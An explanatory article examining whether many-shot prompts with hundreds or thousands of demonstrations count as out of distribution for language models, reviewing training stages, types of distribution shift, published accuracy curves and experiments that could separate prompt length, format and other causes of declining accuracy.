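# Whether very long many-shot prompts are out of distribution for large language models

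## Many-shot prompts and what "out of distribution" means for them

Many-shot prompting gives a large language model hundreds or thousands of worked examples before the question. It grew out of few-shot prompting, which uses only a handful, once models could accept longer inputs. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the same numbers. Accuracy often rises with the number of examples, and on some tasks it then levels off or falls. One proposed explanation is that such prompts are "out of distribution", because the model's training text seldom contained anything so long or of that form. Whether this is right depends on what the phrase means, which in turn depends on how these models are trained.

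### Tokens, training stages and the prompt

A language model handles text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are mostly common words and fragments of words. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries for Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one, appending it to the sequence and repeating. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. It is 262,144 tokens for Apertus 1.5 and a million for the frontier model used for comparison in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

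Language models are trained in stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pre-training, the model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. A shorter "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. Training sequences in both stages are 8,192 tokens long, because long sequences take a lot of computation. Long-context extension then raises the context window to about 65,000 tokens, using a further 50 billion training tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. Other developers extend the window further and in steps. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes extending it to 32,000,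 then 128,000, then 512,000 tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers fine-tune the base model on example responses, which means they continue adjusting its weights on a smaller, chosen set of data. They also train it on pairs of better and worse answers and apply reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check.

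In-context learning happens after training, with the weights fixed. The user puts demonstrations of a task into the prompt, and the model performs the task on a new input. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way. A demonstration, or shot, is one input with its correct output. Here is a two-shot prompt for intent classification, which means sorting messages by what the sender wants. The labels come from Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' queries, and the messages are invented.

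```
Message: My card vanished somewhere on the train this morning.
Intent: lost or stolen card

Message: I tried to add £50 and the app refused it.
Intent: top up failed

Message: Someone took my wallet and the card was in it.
Intent:
```

The model's continuation is its answer. A many-shot version has the same layout with far more filled-in pairs. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that demonstrations from Clinic-150, a dataset with 151 intents, average 22.3 tokens each, including formatting. At that length, 2,000 demonstrations take about 44,000 tokens. The original Llama 2, with a window of about 4,000 tokens, could hold fewer than 200 of them. The 2,000-demonstration prompt is more than five times as long as an Olmo 3 pre-training sequence, but it fits in Olmo 3's extended window and fills about a sixth of Apertus 1.5's.

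The length of a many-shot prompt depends on the length of each demonstration as well as the number of demonstrations. Two thousand demonstrations from Banking-77, which average 27.4 tokens each, total about 55,000 tokens. SAMSum demonstrations each contain a conversation and its summary and average 168 tokens, so two thousand of them would take about 336,000 tokens, more than Apertus 1.5 accepts.

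### Three kinds of shift

The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different kinds of text turn up in training. Distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one from which later inputs come. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure it by the total variation distance,

Δ = sup_A | P_train(A) − P_test(A) |,

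where A ranges over all sets of possible cases. Δ is thus the largest disagreement between the two distributions about how probable any set of cases is. It equals 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Their subject is step-by-step reasoning, and they divide the shift into task, length and format. The same division suits many-shot prompts, with some change of content: format shift in their experiments means stray tokens that the experimenters insert, delete or replace, while for a many-shot prompt the unusual thing is the long run of demonstrations itself.

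Length shift means that the prompt has more tokens than training sequences commonly had, or larger distances between related tokens. Business prose and questions about documents are both common in training text, but a prompt that gives a 50,000-token company report and then asks who signed it can put some 50,000 tokens between the question and a signature on the first page. Such inputs can be rare in training even when the model's context window is large enough to accept them. According to Ettinger and colleagues' figures for the smaller Olmo 3 model, documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in the extension stage supply about 13 billion of roughly 6 trillion training tokens, or 0.2 per cent. Earlier stages split any longer documents into pieces of at most 8,192 tokens. A 44,000-token prompt therefore fits in Olmo 3's context window but is much longer than most of the sequences it was trained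 on.

Format shift means that the prompt is a long run of demonstrations in one format. A prompt of 150 one-line film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", has format shift without the other two shifts. At 22 tokens each, the demonstrations take 3,300 tokens, well under half an Olmo 3 pre-training sequence, and judging the tone of a review is a very familiar task. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the transitions make the format unusual. A prompt goes from input to label, from label to separator, and from separator to the next input, and they say the last two transitions hardly appear in pre-training data. In the bank prompt above, a label is followed by a blank line and then an unrelated customer, a sequence that is rare in ordinary prose. However, they assert this without counting such transitions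 in training text, and quizzes, glossaries and phrasebooks come fairly close to the format.

An example of task shift is a version of the bank prompt with only four demonstrations, in which the label depends on whether the third word of the message has an odd number of letters. The prompt is short and its question-and-answer format is common in textbooks, but the rule linking input to output is very unlikely to have occurred in training. This task demands what Mao and colleagues call skill learning, in which the model acquires a new rule from the prompt. In skill recognition, the demonstrations only help the model select a rule it acquired in pre-training. Unfamiliar inputs alone do not amount to task shift. If the bank's customers start writing in a different slang but the right label for each message stays the same, only the inputs have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift.

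The 2,000-demonstration intent prompt has little task shift, since sorting messages by topic is fairly common. It has considerable shift in length and form, and the two grow together because each added demonstration lengthens both the prompt and the run of demonstrations. A drop in accuracy at high shot counts therefore cannot be attributed to either one without controls that vary length and form separately.

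### Rare inputs and failed ones

That an input was rare in training is a fact about the data. Whether the model handles it badly is a separate matter, and the phrase "out of distribution" tends to run the two together. The formal treatment shows the gap quite clearly. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new inputs satisfies

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

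where R_train is the average error on n training samples and B is the largest error possible on any one case. This is an upper limit. It allows the error to grow with Δ and does not require it to.

For many-shot prompts, the limit is uninformative. Let A be the set of all prompts with at least 500 demonstrations. Every test prompt belongs to A, so P_test(A) = 1. If one training sequence in a million belonged to A, Δ would be at least 0.999999, and the middle term alone would be nearly 2B. No error can exceed B, so the inequality holds for any model, whether flawless or useless. Even a precise measurement of how rare many-shot prompts are will not show how well a model performs on them.

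Models can sometimes handle inputs that training excluded entirely, and in one experiment this depended on how varied the training tasks were. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) to infer a rule from 50 input-output pairs. Each rule was a weighted sum of ten numbers, and its weights corresponded to a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. Training used only rules from a cap around one pole of the sphere. When the cap extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the transformers solved new rules inside it but failed on rules outside it. With a wider cap, they did about equally well over the whole sphere, including the opposite pole, although training had included no rules near that pole. Adding noise to the data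 raised the threshold to about 135 degrees.

There is a comparable theoretical result for length. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of in-context learning in which a test prompt longer than the training prompts can only lower the error, because additional examples give a better estimate of the data. This result concerns the information in the examples, but a real transformer also has to use that information across distances that were rare in its training. The theorem therefore removes one reason to expect harm from length shift, but others remain.

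Distribution shift is by far the best explanation for some other failures. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to transform four-letter strings step by step, then tested them on other lengths. The models failed on both five-letter and three-letter strings. Difficulty can't explain this result, because three-letter strings are no harder than four-letter ones. The wrong answers also support shift as the explanation, since the models added or dropped letters so that the output resembled the length they had trained on.

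Diminishing returns from many-shot prompts are usually harder to interpret. On Banking-77, Upasani and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stopped improving at roughly 50 to 70 demonstrations per class, or 3,850 to 5,390 across all 77 classes. They suggest that by then further demonstrations mostly repeat what earlier ones supplied, and that in very long prompts the demonstrations compete for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights earlier tokens when it predicts the next. They did not test this hypothesis against others. If redundancy is the cause, the curve would flatten for any model, even one trained only on many-shot prompts. Competition for attention is less clearly an alternative to the out-of-distribution explanation, because suitable training might well teach a model to spread its attention better.

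### A question that an experiment can answer

Calling a many-shot prompt "out of distribution" explains a model's failure on it only if the shift from the training data caused the failure. In that case, the same model would do better if its training had contained more prompts of this length or form. To test this, one could train two copies of a model on the same number of tokens. The copies would differ only in that long prompts, or runs of demonstrations, replace some of the ordinary text in one copy's training data. The task being tested would be kept out of both. If the altered copy does better on the many-shot prompt, the shift was at least part of the cause. If the two do equally well, the prompt's rarity doesn't explain the failure. The answer can differ for length and for form, and from one model to another.

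Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment for task shift. Their models scored 100 per cent on familiar combinations of letter operations and about zero on unfamiliar ones. Scores improved rapidly after fine-tuning on data in which around 0.015 per cent of the examples showed the missing operations, so in that setting the gap in the data was plainly the cause of the failure. But the added examples were of the tested task. For many-shot prompts, the interesting result would be a gain on tasks still missing from the data.

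Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come nearer to that in *MachineLearningLM*. They continued training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available assistant model, on prompts built from about three million synthetic table-prediction problems, with up to 1,024 demonstrations each. On real tables not used in this training, accuracy rose steadily as the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 1,024. The gains also held in prompts of up to 131,000 tokens, although the added training used prompts of at most 32,000. This is good evidence that many-shot ability responds to training data, but weaker evidence about which shift mattered, because the added prompts combined long inputs, runs of demonstrations and extensive practice with numerical tables.

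The training data for most commercial models are not public, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so nobody outside the developer can run the experiment or even measure the shift.

The answer matters mainly to people who have a few thousand labelled examples and must choose between putting them in a prompt and fine-tuning a model on them. If distribution shift causes the plateau, developers can fix it by adding many-shot text to training, and a prompt that performs poorly now is worth trying again on a model with different training. If the later examples are merely redundant, a longer prompt won't help with any model.

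Prompting and fine-tuning are close enough that this could decide between them. Bertsch and colleagues found that with relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On Clinic-150, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning ever overtook prompting at an equal number of examples. On most of their datasets, however, full fine-tuning on far more examples than a prompt could hold gave the best accuracy. A fine-tuned model also needs less compute per answer because it processes only the new message, while a prompted one must attend to all 44,000 tokens every time, even when the processed demonstrations are stored. They judge that when the compute needed to run the model is the main concern, fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may still be preferable to prompting with 1,000.

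## What happens to accuracy as examples are added

In published experiments, accuracy has risen, flattened or fallen as demonstrations were added. The result depends on the task, the model and the largest number of demonstrations tested, since an experiment that stops at 500 cannot show a fall at 900. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and the strongest current systems are much more capable.

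### An early test with up to 2,000 demonstrations

Li, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples*, ran one of the earliest tests at this scale. Popular models then accepted about 2,000 tokens, so the researchers built their own, EvaLM. They trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, but it could accept far longer ones because its attention mechanism compresses distant text and its position signals repeat in a cycle. They built two versions, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, both very small by current standards. They gave each version between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations of ten tasks, including judging the tone of film reviews, sorting news by topic and answering questions about a passage.

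Li and colleagues used held-out examples to choose the best number of demonstrations for each dataset. With those numbers, the larger model averaged 57.0 per cent, against 49.6 per cent with no demonstrations. The best numbers averaged 152 and ranged from 8, for questions about a paragraph, to 372, for working out what a pronoun refers to. Demonstrations did not help on some tasks, such as film reviews, where the smaller model scored 61.4 per cent without them and 61.0 with them. Its accuracy at sorting questions into six types, however, rose from 21.8 to 49.6 per cent. No version of the model did best with more than 1,280 demonstrations on any dataset, although Li and colleagues tested up to 2,000.

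The full curve for question sorting shows that the smaller model's accuracy peaked within 128 demonstrations, at around 2,000 tokens, and then fell quickly. The model was trained on sequences four times that long, so the decline began well within its trained length. Each prompt used the demonstrations most similar to the question, so longer prompts also included less relevant ones. However, the trend was similar on news topics, where the demonstrations were chosen at random.

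Li and colleagues changed the peak in accuracy by fine-tuning copies of EvaLM on sequences packed with worked examples of other tasks. A copy tuned on 8,192-token sequences reached a higher peak, and its accuracy fell less steeply afterwards. Another, tuned on sequences twice as long, improved steadily up to 768 demonstrations, or about 15,000 tokens, and dropped rapidly at around 20,000 tokens. The number of demonstrations EvaLM could use therefore depended partly on its training, at least in a model this small.

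### Sorting short texts into many classes

By 2024, methods for extending context windows had made such tests possible on models twenty times the size of the smaller EvaLM. Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets, including Banking-77 and Clinic-150, with demonstrations 21 to 27 tokens long. For each number of demonstrations, they averaged results over ten random selections, tested on 250 held-out items and restricted the model's output to valid labels. Their main model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 whose context window other researchers had extended to 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised its accuracy by 36.8 points on average.

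The largest prompts held 1,750 or 2,000 demonstrations, totaling 41,000 to 48,000 tokens. They stayed within the range that the model's long-context extension covered, so the experiment doesn't show what happens beyond it. The results for this model were as follows.

| Dataset | Labels | Demonstrations needed for 95% of best accuracy | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the longest prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
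| TREC (question types) | 6 | 75 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| TREC-fine (finer question types) | 50 | 500 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 500 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 750 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 1,000 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

Datasets with more labels needed more demonstrations before accuracy levelled off, but the number per label stayed between about 7 and 13. To test whether the number of labels determines where this happens, Bertsch and colleagues removed half of the labels at random. Accuracy then levelled off earlier on Banking-77, at 29 per cent of the context window instead of 43, but later on TREC-fine, at 32 per cent instead of 25, so something else about the datasets must matter too.

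None of these curves fell much after its peak. Bertsch and colleagues ran all five datasets on five models of about 7 billion parameters: three versions of Llama 2 with different context windows, a Mistral model and a Qwen 2.5 model. With randomly chosen demonstrations, accuracy at the longest prompt was never more than 2.3 points below the best at any count. The result also fits the plateau that Upasani and colleagues found on Banking-77 at 50 to 70 demonstrations per class, since a curve can reach 95 per cent of its best at ten per class and still rise slowly well beyond that.

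Choosing demonstrations that resemble the question made much of this length unnecessary. When Bertsch and colleagues found such demonstrations with a keyword search, accuracy on Banking-77 was 51.5 points higher than with random selection for one demonstration and 4.9 points higher for 1,500. The original Llama 2, whose window held about 100 Banking-77 demonstrations, reached 93.2 per cent with retrieved ones, while the 80,000-token version peaked at 88.1 per cent with up to 1,750 random ones. Bertsch and colleagues take these results, together with experiments that restricted attention between demonstrations, as evidence that the model mostly looks up similar examples.

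Bertsch and colleagues trained each fine-tuned model for 30 passes over the data and kept the version that scored highest on the test set itself. They acknowledge that this gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage, so prompting's lead with few examples is, if anything, underestimated. They attribute fine-tuning's weak results on Clinic-150 to the dataset's number of labels, since a classifier with more classes needs more data.

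The study's only dataset outside classification was SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries. Scores, which compared the wording of two summaries by meaning, rose slightly as demonstrations were added, up to at least 250. The best score was 79.8 for the original Llama 2 and 81.2 for the version with the 80,000-token window.

Larger models levelled off sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both leading models of 2024, between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy kept rising beyond the usual number of few-shot examples, then flattened. The models were free to give invalid labels, and part of the improvement came from learning which labels exist. Invalid answers kept getting rarer after accuracy stopped rising. The researchers tested each number of demonstrations only once, so small changes in either model's results mean little.

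LongICLBench, a benchmark published in the same year, reported less favourable results. It tests classification with 28 to 174 classes in prompts of 2,000 to 50,000 tokens, and longer prompts did not reliably help on several of its tasks. Bertsch and colleagues reply that models do poorly on those tasks for reasons unrelated to long prompts. They found accuracy near zero at every length on Discovery, which asks for the linking word that belongs between two sentences. On TacRED, which asks how two names in a sentence are related, accuracy already fell between 1 and 10 demonstrations. Both studies found improvement on Banking-77, the only dataset they shared.

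The reply is convincing. A curve that stays near zero can't show that length did harm, and a fall within the first ten demonstrations has nothing to do with prompts of 50,000 tokens. But leaving such tasks out limits Bertsch and colleagues' conclusion to tasks that a 7-billion-parameter model can already do reasonably well with a few demonstrations. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.195 on Discovery in a later study, well above the 0.006 or so expected from guessing among 174 classes.

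### Translation, summaries and reasoning

That later study, *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek and colleagues, 2024), covers 18 datasets: five classification tasks from LongICLBench, six tasks translating from English, four reasoning tasks and three summarisation tasks. Baek and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a window of one million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with two million, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 128,000. They started with one demonstration and doubled the number until they filled the window or ran out of data.

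With Gemini 1.5 Pro, scores generally rose with the number of examples in all four kinds of task. In summarisation, which has the longest examples, scores then fell once the prompt held very many. Selecting examples for similarity, variety or difficulty made little difference when the prompt held 64. Only 18 of 216 comparisons with random selection showed a statistically significant improvement. Bertsch and colleagues found a larger effect of selection, and Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller context windows of the models Bertsch and colleagues tested.

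For translation, reasoning and classification, the real examples filled only a small part of the Gemini context windows. Baek and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 more for each task and kept the better half. Adding these raised the model's accuracy on questions about dates from 0.854 to 0.927. Translation scores, which measure overlap in spelling with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.439 to 0.469 for Northern Kurdish and from 0.419 to 0.437 for Ewe. The average over all 15 datasets rose from 0.574 to 0.601. Scores on many of these tasks had therefore not yet levelled off when the real examples ran out. They levelled off as more synthetic examples were added, when the prompt still filled less than 3 per cent of the window.

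The low-resource translation tasks also depended most on the examples being right. Baek and colleagues swapped the outputs of some demonstrations for the outputs of others. Performance stayed fairly stable when fewer than a quarter of the demonstrations were wrong. Above that share it declined notably, and more so for translation into Bemba and Ewe. They suggest that the models have less prior knowledge of these languages and so rely more on the prompt.

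To test much longer prompts, they kept doubling the number of examples, repeating them once a dataset ran out. They reasoned that a model able to use its whole context window should do equally well with the duplicates. But scores generally began to decline once the prompt filled more than 25 per cent of the window (250,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500,000 for Pro). The fall was largest in XSum, which asks for a very short summary of a news article, and in two reasoning tasks, one about dates and one about tracking objects as people swap them.

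For the reasoning tasks, this is weak evidence about the effect of adding new examples. If real and synthetic examples together took up under 3 per cent of the window, a prompt that fills a quarter of it must consist mostly of repeats, and text that repeats the same few hundred problems many times is unusual in itself. The decline in summarisation is better evidence, because Baek and colleagues list only the other three kinds of task as short of examples.

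Many reasoning tasks leave little room for extra demonstrations to improve accuracy. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) looked for tasks on which GPT-4.1 benefits from a many-shot prompt. They tried the reasoning tasks from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which included school and competition mathematics, difficult science questions and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. According to Bertsch and colleagues, the 2024 study found improvements over few-shot prompts with Gemini 1.5. With GPT-4.1, only eight tasks, all from BIG-Bench Hard, improved by more than one percentage point.

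On those eight tasks, average accuracy was 87.1 per cent with 8 demonstrations and 91.0 per cent with 100 or 150, while the prompt grew from about 2,300 tokens to about 42,500. Honda and colleagues selected these tasks because accuracy on them improves, so the 3.9-point gain is closer to a best case than to a typical one. On some tasks, accuracy also dropped suddenly at intermediate counts before recovering, and they point out that a list of demonstrations does not show why. They add that when a model already solves a task from a few demonstrations, a large number may distract it from the required output format.

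They then used GPT-4.1 to condense all the demonstrations into a page of advice. With this page and two demonstrations, about 2,000 tokens in all, the model averaged 90.0 per cent. This prompt kept most of the long prompt's gain at one-twentieth of the length. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, some of the eight tasks showed no gain from a many-shot prompt.

### Curves that turn down

The clearest declines come from smaller open models, and several involve mathematics. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested four models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, using problems and solutions written by a Qwen mathematics model. In all four, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of demonstrations increased.

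Hu and colleagues then tested two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters and million-token context windows, on up to 1,300 demonstrations. Beyond 900, accuracy dropped sharply in both, although the larger model held up better throughout. They averaged 20 runs at each count, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A worked solution is much longer than a bank customer's message. If solutions averaged 300 tokens, 900 of them would take 270,000 tokens, about four times the longest prompt Bertsch and colleagues tested.

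They conclude that language models are "effective few-shot learners but not many-shot learners". This is broader than their evidence, which covers mathematics problems from a single source and mostly small models. Their results favoured fine-tuning more clearly than those of Bertsch and colleagues. Prompting with three demonstrations matched fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, but with more data fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse.

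*AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, though its models date from 2024. The table gives its results for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. A dash means the computer ran out of memory.

| Task | No demonstrations | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
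| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 29.8 | 31.8 | 56.0 | 52.2 | – |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 30.9 | 23.6 | – |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 13.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 | 45.6 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | – |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | – |

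Between 256 and 512 demonstrations, accuracy rose on three tasks and fell on four. In mathematics, it tripled on SVAMP but halved on MathQA. Accuracy on QNLI fell slightly at 512 demonstrations and by another ten points at 1,024. On GSM8K, accuracy was lower with 8 demonstrations than with none, and with 256 it was only the same as with none.

Some of these changes in accuracy probably reflect how the model worded its answers. QNLI has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent, yet the model scored 20.3 per cent without demonstrations. Most of its errors there must have been answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. It is also odd that the model did much worse on simple arithmetic problems than on the longer ones in GSM8K. The later drops could also be due to answers in the wrong form, if the model departs from the expected form when the prompt is very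 long, or they could be real mistakes. Exact-match scores don't distinguish between the two.

Ou and colleagues propose choosing the number of demonstrations separately for each question. Their method ranks the demonstrations by relevance and adds them in order until the model is confident that it can answer. This brought accuracy to 82.5 per cent on QNLI and 79.0 per cent on SVAMP. Because the method changes which demonstrations the model receives as well as how many, these gains don't show that reducing the number alone would have improved accuracy.

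Newer models can lose accuracy with as few as three demonstrations. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) tested small models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families on five tasks. It compared a prompt containing three randomly chosen worked solutions with an instruction to reason step by step or, for one agent task, a basic task prompt. The demonstrations raised the average score in seven of the 15 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other eight. Many of the differences were small, but on competition mathematics Ministral's score fell from 87.5 to 68.1 per cent, while Gemma's rose from 67.7 to 77.9.

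This result comes from prompts with only three demonstrations, so it isn't direct evidence about many-shot prompts. But it does mean that a many-shot score below the score with no demonstrations doesn't by itself show that the prompt was too long, because accuracy may already have fallen with three demonstrations. Format also affects the scores. Gemma often left out the required box around the final answer, and worked solutions may have made it more likely to include one. Zhang and colleagues also observe that long contexts can reduce the benefit of useful information in demonstrations.

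### Which tasks rise, level off or fall

Accuracy improves most dependably when models sort short texts into dozens of classes. For models of around 7 billion parameters, accuracy on this task keeps rising for hundreds of demonstrations and sometimes thousands. Translation into languages such as Ewe and Northern Kurdish kept improving after the real examples ran out. Accuracy levels off early when a strong model is given an easy task, as with intent classification on the leading models of 2024. On most of the reasoning tasks that Honda and colleagues tried with GPT-4.1, many demonstrations were barely better than a few. Some tasks stay difficult even with many demonstrations. Ou and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 1,024 demonstrations, and it answered only 23 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly.

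Declines are clearest in news summarisation, long mathematical solutions and some tasks that require reading a passage or comparing two texts. Whether a task involves reasoning doesn't predict much, because accuracy rises on some mathematics datasets and falls on others. The trend also depends on the model. On CoLA, Qwen 2.5 was still improving slightly at 1,024 demonstrations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama peaked at 512, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama moved between 50 and 60 per cent with no clear direction.

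There is also no common length at which accuracy starts to fall. The smaller EvaLM began to lose accuracy after about 2,000 tokens, while the Gemini models generally began to lose it only after several hundred thousand. The 80,000-token version of Llama 2 showed almost no loss at 48,000 tokens.

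## How to tell distribution shift from other causes of failure

Distribution shift is only one reason why accuracy might stop rising, or fall, as a prompt gains demonstrations. The model may already do the task about as well as the scoring allows. The demonstrations may leave out some labels or contain wrong ones. Some may steer the model towards a wrong answer. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) sorted demonstrations by whether they led the model to the right answer for a given question, and found that prompts with a single helpful demonstration did significantly better than the usual prompts with several. The model may also write its answer in a form that the scoring rejects, or pay less attention to the relevant demonstrations as others compete with them. A transformer may also learn less from each example in a prompt than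 it would from fine-tuning, however familiar the prompt is.

The table gives the curve that each cause would produce and a result that would support it.

| Cause | Expected curve | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Length shift | Flattens or falls at a similar token count, whatever the number of demonstrations | Neutral filler does harm too, and training on long text of any kind helps |
| Format shift | Worsens with the number of demonstrations, even in short prompts | Training on runs of demonstrations from other tasks helps |
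| Task shift | Starts low and rises slowly, if at all | A familiar rule works well in a prompt of the same length and form |
| Task already solved | Flat and near the ceiling after a few demonstrations | Harder questions of the same type bring back the rise |
| Missing labels | Rises until every label has appeared | Errors fall mostly on the absent labels |
| Wrong labels | Levels off below the ceiling | Correcting the labels raises the plateau |
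| Misleading demonstrations | Drops when particular demonstrations enter the prompt | Swapping them for others of equal length restores accuracy |
| Broken output format | Falls as invalid answers increase | Restricting the output to valid answers removes the fall |
| Weaker attention | Falls as similar demonstrations with other labels accumulate | Neutral filler of the same length does much less harm |
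| Inefficient learning | Flattens while the examples still hold unused information | Fine-tuning on the same examples does better, and many-shot training doesn't close the gap |

Several causes can act at once, and a few of the rows overlap: weaker attention, for example, may itself result from length shift.

The effect of missing labels is easy to estimate. If k labels are equally common, the chance that n random demonstrations omit a given label is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For the 151 labels of Clinic-150, this chance is 72 per cent with 50 demonstrations, 37 per cent with 150 and 4 per cent with 500. Missing labels could therefore explain much of the early improvement of the 80,000-token Llama 2 on that dataset, but at most about 4 percentage points of its gain after 500 demonstrations.

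### Varying length and number separately

An experimenter can vary prompt length and the number of demonstrations separately by adding filler text unrelated to the task. Suppose that each demonstration takes 22 tokens, and that the experiment tests 30 and 300 demonstrations at each of two prompt lengths, 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. The demonstrations take up 660 or 6,600 tokens, and filler makes up the rest. The shorter prompt fits in an Olmo 3 pre-training sequence, while the longer one is almost six times as long as that sequence. The accuracies below are invented.

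| | 8,000 tokens | 48,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 70% | 66% |
| 300 demonstrations | 85% | 74% |

The extra length lowers the score by 4 points with 30 demonstrations and by 11 points with 300. The extra demonstrations raise it by 15 points in the short prompt and by 8 in the long one. An experiment that compared only the 30-demonstration short prompt with the 300-demonstration long one would find scores of 70 and 74 per cent. The extra demonstrations are still very useful, but the length cancels most of their benefit, so the 4-point gain looks like a curve levelling off.

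Rising accuracy as examples are added doesn't rule out distribution shift, because the model may still do much worse than it would after training on longer prompts.

A drop in accuracy as demonstrations are added does not prove distribution shift either. Suppose another model is tested at two prompt lengths, and scores 70 and 69 per cent with 30 demonstrations and 62 and 61 per cent with 300. Length makes almost no difference, and the additional demonstrations lower accuracy even in a prompt of ordinary length. Format shift could cause this, but so could wrong labels or misleading demonstrations.

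Putting filler between the demonstrations spreads them over the whole prompt, but it also breaks up the unbroken run that makes the format unusual. If all the filler goes before the first demonstration, the run stays intact, but the demonstrations are about as close to the question as they were without filler. Both placements are worth testing. Longer wordings of the same demonstrations would avoid the need for filler, but they might also make the examples clearer or more confusing.

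The kind of filler matters even more. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked small models to find a four-digit code in a long text, and compared several fillers at equal lengths. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96 to 99 per cent when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. It was only 48 to 54 per cent when the same filler was masked, so that the model could not attend to it but it still took up positions. Liu argues that masking introduces a distribution shift of its own, because it creates long gaps between positions that the model never met in training. If so, masking does not isolate the effect of length, even though it leaves nothing to distract the model.

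Whitespace is also a poor choice of filler. On multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral filler lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1 to 57.5 per cent, while whitespace lowered it to 36.0. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used whitespace and masking for its length-only tests, so its finding that length alone does harm depends partly on whether those are fair controls. *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack* (2024) reports that irrelevant prose can also lower accuracy when it precedes the demonstrations.

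Liu's experiment also shows how content can change unnoticed as length grows. Some of the texts contained statements that gave a different code for the item being asked about. Because Liu generated these texts at random, the longer ones contained more such statements, with an average of 0.8 in a 512-token text and 50.5 in a 32,768-token text. In a many-shot prompt, the closest counterpart is a demonstration that resembles the question but has a different label. A long prompt contains more of these than a short one, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of prompt length or the number of demonstrations also has to hold the number of these similar demonstrations constant.

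### Changing the demonstrations

Repeating the same demonstrations makes the prompt and its run of examples longer without adding information. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), new demonstrations raised accuracy, while repeated ones left it largely unchanged. In the Lifelong ICL experiments, accuracy rose with some repetition and then dropped with more. If repetition doesn't change accuracy at the same counts where new demonstrations also stop helping, redundancy is enough to explain the plateau. If repetition lowers accuracy, the prompt's length or form is probably doing harm, though the cause could also be the repetition itself, since repeated text is unusual.

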